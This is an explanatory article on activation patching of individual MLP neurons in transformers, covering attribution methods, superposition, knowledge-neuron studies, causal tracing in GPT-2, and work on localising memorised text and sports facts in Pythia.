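# Patching individual MLP neurons in transformers: why importance often spreads over hundreds of neurons

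## What does it mean to patch one MLP neuron?

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a neural network matter for a particular answer. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the value of some internal part, then runs it on a second input with the saved value substituted for that part's own, and measures how much the output changes. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. The patched part can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron. Replacing the output of one layer in a language model can change the model's answer a great deal, while replacing that layer's neurons one at a time often produces hundreds of tiny changes, with no neuron standing out.

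The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions, so each feature is spread across many neurons. This may well be right, but other things can also make every individual neuron look unimportant, including flaws in the single-neuron test itself, so the explanation needs checking in each case.

### The layer and its neurons

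Language models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. MLP layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, process each position separately. A final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

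An MLP layer of the plain kind multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix W_up, which gives a longer vector. It then passes each coordinate of that vector through GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and flattens large negative ones to almost zero. A second matrix, W_down, brings the result back to the width of the stream. Leaving out bias terms:

MLP(x) = W_down · h, with h = GELU(W_up · x)

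An MLP neuron is one coordinate of h, the hidden activation after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. In GPT-2 small, h has 3,072 coordinates, compared with 768 in the residual stream. With 12 MLP layers, the model has 36,864 MLP neurons.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to taking a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. If v_i is the i-th column of W_down, then

MLP(x) = Σ h_i · v_i

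where the sum runs over all the neurons of the layer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, built their analysis of GPT-2 on this identity. Training fixes the output vector v_i once and for all; the activation h_i changes with the prompt. It follows that replacing h_i by some other value h_i′ shifts the layer's output by exactly (h_i′ − h_i) · v_i. One neuron can push the stream along one line only, and patching the whole layer is the sum of all 3,072 pushes made together.

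Most newer models use a gated layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several kinds, of which the best known is SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = W_down · h, with h = Swish(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)

Swish is a curve much like GELU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third to keep the comparison fair. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted the design. The names of the matrices vary. For example, *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) applies Swish to the matrix it labels "up" and leaves the "gate" linear. The neuron is the coordinate of the product either way, and the sum over neurons holds as before. Gating matters for patching because a gated neuron can take large values of either sign, and so can push the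 stream both ways along its line, whereas a plain GELU neuron is either near zero or positive.

### Why these coordinates and not others

Any set of axes could describe h, but its own coordinates are called "neurons" because the nonlinearity singles them out. GELU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating a vector before applying GELU gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. The residual stream's coordinates are not special in this way. If you rotated the stream by a fixed matrix and built the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, the model would still compute the same function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for its directions. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they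 will.

The MLP output is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, so its coordinates are stream coordinates, not neurons, although some papers have treated them as neurons. In GPT-2 small, the output has 768 coordinates, each a mixture of all 3,072 neurons, and nothing in the arithmetic favours one axis over another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons used MLP outputs as the neuron baseline. When they used the activations before the down-projection instead, the circuits they found (subsets of units that account for a behaviour) were about 100 times smaller.

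In practice the stream's axes are slightly less arbitrary than the theory implies. Large transformers have a few stream coordinates with values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced such outliers in a 200-million-parameter model and ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as the cause. The leading candidate was then Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately. A later replication on a small model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found that the effect disappears under plain stochastic gradient descent. The outliers are a side effect of training and give no reason to treat a stream coordinate as a unit of computation.

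### One patching run

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. With a single neuron as the target, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the neuron's activation at a chosen token, for instance the last token of the landmark's name.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits. The replacement name should have as many tokens as the original, so that positions match.
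3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite that one neuron at that one token with the saved clean value. Everything downstream recomputes.

The measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In an invented example, it is +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and −3.9 on the patched run, so the neuron's effect is 0.1. Zhang and Nanda divide this effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, here 8, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. This neuron scores 0.0125.

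Because these effects are so small, the choice of measure matters. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so it shows small contributions at roughly their true size. Probability depends exponentially on the logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse still, because it doesn't change until a contribution is enough to change the model's answer. The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted model strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the "Rome" logit and look like a partial recovery of "Paris".

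Some researchers make the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's tokens instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda, who recommend the swap, found that the two methods can identify different components as important. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use.

The run above restores a clean value inside a corrupted run. One can also put a corrupted value into a clean run. Restoring tests whether a unit is sufficient to bring the answer back, and corrupting tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one MLP neuron fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting either the head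 or the neuron breaks the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, since its clean value already reflects everything upstream of it, but restoring the head alone does not if "Peace" is still missing. When two units can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one is enough, but corrupting only one leaves the answer intact.

### Direct and total effects

Patching a neuron changes the model's output in two ways. The direct effect comes from the neuron's output vector, which stays in the residual stream until the unembedding matrix maps it to logits. The indirect effect comes from later layers, which take the changed stream as input and produce different outputs. Ordinary patching measures the combined effect. Researchers separate the two with path patching, in which the change reaches only one chosen target downstream.

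In factual recall, the final matrix predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. A neuron patched at an earlier token, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower", therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero and can affect the prediction only through later attention layers. A method that scores neurons only by how much their output vectors favour "Paris" doesn't measure what such a neuron did at the landmark's name.

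### Removing a neuron without a second prompt

Ablation removes a unit's information without needing a matched pair of prompts. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a randomly chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Zeroing even an unimportant unit can also break the model by taking it outside its normal range. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, prefer patching in values from corrupted prompts, but they consider mean ablation a reasonable substitute and would expect it to give similar results.

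The larger difference is that mean ablation can remove any information a neuron carries, while a matched patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model has to represent that the text is English, that a place name should follow, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a neuron that carries any of these can hurt the answer. Patching in the neuron's value from "The Louvre is in" tests only for the landmark, because both prompts have the same language and sentence form. A neuron can therefore matter a lot under mean ablation and not at all under a matched patch, so counts of "important neurons" from studies that used different interventions are not directly comparable.

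### From patches to attribution scores

Each patch takes one run of the model, so patching every layer is quick but patching every neuron is very slow. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models that each have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The count is much higher if the same neuron at different tokens is treated as separate units. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and the runs have to be repeated for every further prompt pair.

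Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced after work at Anthropic, replaces all these runs with an estimate. Calculus gives the slope of the logit difference with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. The estimated effect of moving a neuron from its current value to its patched value is the distance times the slope:

score_i = (h_i′ − h_i) × ∂LD/∂h_i

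where LD is the logit difference and the slope comes from the run that receives the patch. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce this score for every neuron at once. Nanda meant it for exploration, as a way of deciding what to test properly. Kramár and colleagues use it in that spirit: they rank the units by score and then patch the top ones for real. False alarms come out in that second step. A neuron that wrongly scores near zero never gets tested.

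Because the estimate is linear, a layer's score is exactly the sum of its neurons' scores. With real patches, the sum of 3,072 separate effects can be well above or below the effect of patching all the neurons together.

A slope can also mislead when the curve is flat at the point where one measures it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Moving x from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the score is zero too. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same failure in transformers, where the gradient at a single point underestimates connections that matter.

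Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight path between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. When several inputs change together, their scores add up to the total change in the output. Applying the method to the hidden activation of an MLP layer changes all the neurons at once and divides their joint effect, including interactions, among them. This differs from testing each neuron alone.

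In practice, researchers sample only a few points along the path. Hanna and colleagues interpolated between the embeddings of the two prompts and found that five steps were enough. Arora and colleagues interpolated the activations instead, using ten backward passes. They also tried RelP, a score that needs only one backward pass. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values before taking the slope.

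### Polysemantic neurons, distributed representations and superposition

The terms "polysemantic neuron" and "distributed representation" are often used as if they meant the same thing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as legal prose and the names of fish. A distributed representation is a single feature spread across many neurons, similar to what neuroscientists call a population code. Both terms describe what researchers observe inside a network.

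Superposition may explain why importance often spreads over many neurons. According to this hypothesis, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, features interfere, and one active feature also registers weakly as many others. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In one of the toy models that Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained, five features had to share two dimensions. When the features were often present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

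If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, and features will generally be spread across several neurons. But features can also be spread across neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both features use both neurons because neither is aligned with a single neuron, but nothing is in superposition, since there are only as many features as neurons and the two directions are perpendicular. So we would expect superposition to spread patching effects thinly, because features would share many neurons, but finding such a spread does not establish that superposition caused it.

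### A number for "spread"

To say that one layer's effect is more diffuse than another's takes a measure. If e is the effect of patching a single neuron, the effective number of neurons is

N_eff = (Σ|e|)² / Σe²

with both sums over all neurons in the layer. If n neurons have equal effects and the rest have none, N_eff is n. If a single neuron has all the effect, N_eff is 1. Physicists use the same formula under the name of participation ratio.

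Consider two layers whose single-neuron effects both add up to a logit difference of 2.0:

| Layer | Single-neuron effects | Σ\|e\| | Σe² | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 neurons at 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 400 |
| B | 1 neuron at 1.0 and 200 at 0.005 | 2.0 | 1.005 | about 4 |

If the neurons' effects simply add, patching the whole layer would give the same result for both layers. Patching one neuron at a time would reveal an obvious target in layer B, but only effects small enough to overlook in layer A.

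Layer B has an effective number of 4, but half of its total effect comes from the 200 small neurons. The effective number is low because squaring gives the big neuron most of the weight. Reaching 90 per cent of the summed effect takes 161 neurons in layer B and 360 in layer A, a much smaller contrast than 4 against 400. How concentrated an effect is and how many neurons it takes to reproduce it are separate questions, and a study may answer only one of them.

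The measure is also sensitive to noise. Suppose that 2,800 more neurons in layer B each show a meaningless effect of 0.0005, some positive and some negative. These effects don't cancel because the formula takes absolute values, so N_eff rises from about 4 to about 11.5 even though the mechanism is unchanged. Noise in approximate scores over thousands of neurons can therefore make a layer's importance look more spread out than it is.

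## In GPT-2, do the layers that matter for a fact contain neurons that store it?

GPT-2's MLP layers matter for recalling facts, but the evidence that particular neurons store facts is much weaker. Restoring a group of MLP layers at the right token can bring back an answer the model had lost. The neurons that researchers have picked out as storing facts account for only part of such effects. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, removing them even made the right answer more likely.

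### From facts to layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts in GPT-2 XL. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, with 6,400 MLP neurons in each layer. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise as the corruption. They took 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (answer: "Seattle"). They added noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and measured how much restoring each activation raised the probability of the right answer.

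The noise cut that probability from 27.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring it at the prompt's last token, in the top layers, also raised the probability, as one would expect, but the strong effect at the subject's last token in the middle layers was new.

Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues also restored the clean stream at a low layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. This removed the restored stream's effect, which didn't happen when they held the attention outputs instead. So the early layers seem to supply a description of the subject that the middle MLP layers have to process before it can help the answer.

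The 6.6 points, however, came from restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, which have 64,000 neurons at the chosen token. Meng and colleagues did this because restoring one MLP output at a time had "generally negligible effects". The effect was therefore already spread across layers, even without considering individual neurons.

Averaging over prompts at one fixed position also understates how much the MLP layers contribute to some facts. In most prompts, some window of MLP layers nearly restored the answer, and the best window for each prompt raised the answer's probability to 23.6 per cent on average. But the best window wasn't always at the end of the subject. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the effect came mainly from the token "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" had little effect.

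### How much of the peak comes from the method?

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with windows of five layers and 145 pairs of matched prompts. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped the subject for another one. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap.

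This doesn't make the noise result false, and Zhang and Nanda don't say it is. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave the sharper peak. Part of the gap may arise because noise can also hide that the subject is a building. Restoring MLP layers would then bring back general information that a swap between landmarks leaves in place.

The results also depend on how many layers are restored at once. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

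They suggest two reasons why a window of layers can look more important than its layers do separately. When only one layer is patched, the next layer still receives a mostly corrupted residual stream and adds its own corrupted output, which patching the whole window would block. The layers may also perform some step together that none can perform alone.

The choice of measure also affected the results. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Comparing Meng and colleagues' 6.6 points with the logit effect of one neuron under a subject swap would therefore be misleading. A fair comparison would be between a neuron and a single layer, using the same corruption and measure for both.

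### Two ways for a layer to hold a fact

In 2021 Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as key-value memories. The key of neuron i is row k_i of the up-projection W_up, and its value is its output vector v_i. The neuron fires when the incoming vector x points in the direction of its key, and it then adds its value to the residual stream. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.) In the simplest version, a fact would be stored in one neuron, whose key matches "the capital of Ireland" and whose value favours "Dublin". Patching that neuron would have a large effect on this fact and little effect on others.

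Meng and colleagues read the layer differently. They treat the whole activation vector h as a single key, and the down-projection W_down as the memory that turns it into a value. A matrix can store many such pairs if

W_down · h^(j) ≈ m^(j)

for every fact j, where h^(j) is the pattern of activation for that fact's subject and m^(j) is the output that describes it. No single neuron has to stand for the subject or the answer.

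An invented layer with three neurons shows the difference. Suppose the Eiffel Tower activates neurons 1 and 2, the Colosseum neurons 1 and 3, and the Brandenburg Gate neurons 2 and 3, always at strength 1. Let P, R and B be the outputs that favour Paris, Rome and Berlin. The layer gets all three facts right if

- v_1 = (P + R − B)/2
- v_2 = (P + B − R)/2
- v_3 = (R + B − P)/2

since v_1 + v_2 = P, v_1 + v_3 = R and v_2 + v_3 = B. Each neuron takes part in two of the three facts, and no neuron's output vector is the answer to any of them. Zeroing neuron 1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt leaves half of P, plus half of B minus half of R. With three neurons this is a large change, but if each subject activated hundreds of neurons, the share of each could be very small.

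Causal tracing cannot distinguish the two readings, because both use the same formula for the layer's output and patching a whole layer restores all its neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that store particular facts. They studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. Their data covered 27,738 facts in 34 relations, such as the capital of a country, with about nine phrasings per relation.

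They scored each neuron at the position of the blank by integrated gradients. If P(z) is the probability of the right answer when neuron i has activation z, the score is

score_i = h_i × ∫₀¹ P′(αh_i) dα

Only the scored neuron changes in this formula, so the integral equals P(h_i) − P(0), the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone. The method as written therefore approximates zero-ablating one neuron at a time. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps to approximate the integral.

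For each phrasing, they then kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons shared by most phrasings of the fact, to discard neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word. They first set the threshold for "most" at 70 per cent of the phrasings, then raised or lowered it for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The range of "two to five neurons per fact", which people often cite as a discovery, was therefore a target they chose.

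An average of 4.13 neurons per fact passed, and setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent of its original value. Doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. By comparison, setting a similar number of highly active neurons to zero lowered it by only 1.5 per cent. The selected neurons also fired more strongly on web text that mentioned both the subject and the (masked) answer than on text that mentioned only the subject. They were fairly specific to their facts. Two facts in the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and two facts in different relations shared 0.09.

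A 29 per cent drop is large for four neurons out of 36,864, but the rest of the model still gave the answer about 71 per cent of its original probability. The experiment doesn't show how many other neurons contributed. The filter also removes any neuron that carries the fact in only some phrasings, however much it helps there.

Meng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL using a public reimplementation with its default settings. A coarse step cut the thousands of neurons to about 1,000 candidates, and a fine step cut these to ten or fewer. As in BERT, the small final number comes from the filter and doesn't measure how much of the fact the discarded candidates carried.

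The two methods also pointed to different places. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and found most of their knowledge neurons in the top layers. Causal tracing had pointed to middle layers at the end of the subject's name. Both results could be right, since a model can look up a fact at the subject and later use other neurons to turn it into a word. But a knowledge neuron near the output is not evidence that a neuron at the subject stores the fact. Meng and colleagues also computed integrated gradients for whole layer outputs in GPT-2 XL. The resulting maps were scattered, and neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers stood out.

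In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar, looking for neurons in BERT that make a determiner agree with its noun, as in "those horses" rather than "that horses". They found one neuron for plural determiners and another for singular ones. The search identified the plural neuron in every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Silencing it made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also reduced the likelihood of "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one.

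Yet silencing the neurons changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's predictions across the agreement tests that Niu and colleagues report. They conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model. They call the idea that MLP neurons store knowledge an oversimplification at best.

The 5.2 per cent figure deserves limited weight, because a neuron can shift the odds a great deal without reversing a confident prediction. The plural neuron does have a concentrated effect. The stronger evidence against "knowledge" neurons is that grammar and facts gave similar results, with neurons in the same top layers. The search finds influential neurons for many kinds of prediction, and their influence alone doesn't show that they store a fact.

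### Finding information in known neurons

Nobody knows which neurons store a given fact in an ordinary model, so there is nothing to check a search against. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by training new information into neurons they had chosen. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. Separately for each sentence, they picked neurons at random from all layers and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested how many of the chosen neurons each search method could recover.

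They compared five methods:

- **Zero-Out** zeroes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector.
- **Integrated gradients** moves the whole hidden activation of a layer from zero to its normal value, so that all its neurons change together.
- **Slimming** multiplies every neuron by an adjustable number, its mask value, and trains these numbers to keep the sentence intact while a penalty pushes them towards zero.
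- **Hard Concrete** works like Slimming but pushes each mask value close to either 0 or 1.

Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1 per cent of the neurons, then used each method to select 0.1 per cent of all the neurons. The table shows what percentage of the neurons with the planted sentence each method recovered.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
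| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All the methods did far better than chance, so they detect something real. But Zero-Out, which tests neurons one at a time, did much worse in the larger models. In GPT-2 small, where 0.1 per cent of the neurons is about 37, it did nearly as well as the trained masks. In GPT-2 XL, where 0.1 per cent is about 307, it found 14.3 per cent of them, against 47.5 per cent for Hard Concrete.

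Model size alone does not explain this. Chang and colleagues also planted sentences in 1 per cent of the neurons, about 369 in GPT-2 small, and had each method select 1 per cent. Zero-Out's score in that model fell from 54.1 to 24.9 per cent, while Hard Concrete's fell only from 56.4 to 49.5. In GPT-2 XL, Zero-Out found 4.1 per cent of about 3,072 planted neurons, compared with the 1 per cent expected from random choice. The model, the sentences and the training were the same for every method, so Zero-Out, which tests neurons one at a time, was missing neurons that a joint search could find. Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they evaluate many neurons together.

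No method should be expected to find every planted neuron, because some may hold none of the sentence. A neuron whose activation stays near zero on the sentence adds almost nothing to the layer's output, whatever its output vector. The planting is also artificial, since ordinary training doesn't confine a sentence to a random set of neurons. Still, the experiment directly shows that information spread over more neurons can become much harder to find by testing them one at a time.

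### Erasing a memorised passage

Chang and colleagues then tested text that the models had memorised during their original training. They collected 505 passages for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, famous quotations, code and contact details. The models could reproduce these almost word for word from an opening prompt. For each passage, the researchers used the five methods to pick neurons, zeroed them, and counted how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. With the same neurons zeroed, they also counted correct tokens in the other memorised passages, to measure the damage to those.

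They zeroed the same percentage of neurons in every layer except the lowest. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent beforehand. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they zeroed 0.5 per cent of the neurons.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia 6.9B, target | Pythia 6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
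| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random choice | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Half a per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL is about 1,500, which is too many to be a precise location. Zeroing the top 0.1 per cent, about 300 neurons, lowered accuracy on the target by at most 34.6 points, so the model still predicted roughly two-thirds of the tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, zeroing the 0.5 per cent of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 53.2 points on the target and 10.5 points on the other passages.

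These numbers don't estimate how many neurons hold a single fact. For each Pythia passage, for example, the model had to produce 48 tokens, whereas completing a prompt with "Paris" requires only one. Different neurons may support different words in the longer continuation.

When Chang and colleagues erased one mailing address in GPT-2 XL, accuracy on other addresses often fell too. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in the same way. The search may have failed to isolate the right neurons, or the model may use some of the same neurons for related texts; the experiment doesn't show which. Predictions of text in general suffered less. Zeroing the 0.5 per cent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.11 on a random sample.

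Chang and colleagues also tried choosing all of their neurons, about 300, from one layer of GPT-2 XL, using integrated gradients. Zeroing these erased the target passage less well than zeroing the same number spread over all the layers, except in layer 1, where it also badly damaged the other passages. Memorised passages, like the facts in causal tracing, therefore seem to depend on many layers.

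Zero-Out did not come first here either, even though it measures the effect of removing each neuron on its own and the experiment then removes many together. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect of removing one neuron does not reliably predict the effect of removing many.

### Neurons for relations, and neurons that hold answers back

Some neurons may be specific to a relation, such as "is the chief executive of", rather than to a fact. Liu, Chen and colleagues searched for such neurons in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2025). For each of 12 relations, they chose the 3,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts with different subjects.

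For most relations, accuracy fell clearly, while zeroing 3,000 random units changed little. But accuracy fell to zero in only one case, a relation linking landmarks to countries in the larger model. When Liu and colleagues zeroed more units, more facts failed. They describe the effect as cumulative, with different facts in a relation depending on different parts of the group. They also say that facts that are more common in the training data may respond differently from rare ones.

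The groups also overlapped. The relations "mother of" and "father of" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, although their prompts also shared many subjects. Silencing one relation's units sometimes improved answers about another.

These counts do not translate directly into numbers of MLP neurons, because Liu and colleagues count the outputs of all three matrices in the gated layer. The two values that combine into one neuron's activation count as separate units, and so does each coordinate of the layer's output. They also chose units by how well their activity tracked the relation, not by their effect on the answer, so a smaller group chosen by effect might do as much damage.

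In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used the original knowledge-neuron method to score all 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small on 20 factual prompts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, the opposite of the expected result. The probability rose in 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed in two and fell in one.

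Most of these neurons were not specific to a fact. Eight of them appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". On average, 7.3 of each top 20 came from a group of 27 that Balogh calls routing neurons. These respond to general properties of the text, and many push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". In Balogh's account, attention has already brought the answer to the last position, and these neurons suppress it. Balogh also moved the top 20 activations from one country's prompt to another's, for five pairs of countries and capitals. The answer never moved with the activations, and the probability of the original country's answer changed by less than 0.02 points.

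The rise is odd given how Dai and colleagues define their score. Under their formula, zeroing a single neuron with a positive score must lower the probability of the answer. If Balogh's top 20 neurons all had positive scores under that formula, zeroing them together could raise the probability only through interactions between them. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their scores, or changing all the layer's neurons together when computing the scores, could also have put neurons that lower the answer's probability near the top.

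Zeroing is also a rough test for neurons that are active on most text, because it removes their average contribution, which mean ablation would keep. Balogh reports no comparison with 20 random neurons and does not describe filtering the neurons across paraphrases, a step Dai and colleagues included.

The result is good evidence that a neuron with a high attribution score doesn't necessarily store facts. However, it comes from 20 prompts and a single layer, and Balogh found no similar group of routing neurons in the other 11 layers. It also doesn't cover the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where causal tracing locates the recall of facts. A study of athletes and their sports in Pythia examined neurons at that position.

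## Why did a neuron-by-neuron study of sports facts in Pythia find no simple mechanism?

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the recall to five early MLP layers, but couldn't work out how the roughly 50,000 neurons in those layers perform it. The simplest explanation, that many neurons each recognise a few athletes' names and push the model towards those athletes' sports, failed three tests. A more complicated explanation fits some of the evidence but is very hard to test. One neuron did stand out, and it responds to baseball players in general. The team suspects there is little more to find, because facts a model has simply memorised have no common structure.

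### Choosing the task

The Google DeepMind team wanted to take apart a computation that a real model spreads over many neurons. They expected to find one in how models recall facts, since a model always has more facts to learn and so gains by packing them tightly. Facts about people looked especially suitable. "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" share tokens but have little else in common, so a model has to combine the tokens of a name before it can recall anything about the person. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already found evidence that early layers use superposition when they combine tokens, as in "social security".

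Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, with about 10,000 neurons in each MLP layer. It was the smallest model that did well at naming the sports of a large number of athletes. Each prompt gave one solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then a line to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The right answer was always baseball, basketball or American football, so the example used golf to avoid favouring any of them.

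The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. Selecting athletes by whether the model answers correctly can let in lucky guesses. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 athletes and picked a sport at random for each, it would still get about 333 right. The team set the threshold at 50 per cent to exclude most of these guesses.

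### Narrowing the recall to five layers

To find where the answer comes from, the team used path patching from each attention head and MLP layer to the final logits, substituting values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. A few attention heads had most of the direct effect. These heads mostly attend to the last token of the athlete's name, so the residual stream at that token must already contain the sport. The most important head was head 20 in layer 16, and the next five most important heads get much of their information from its output.

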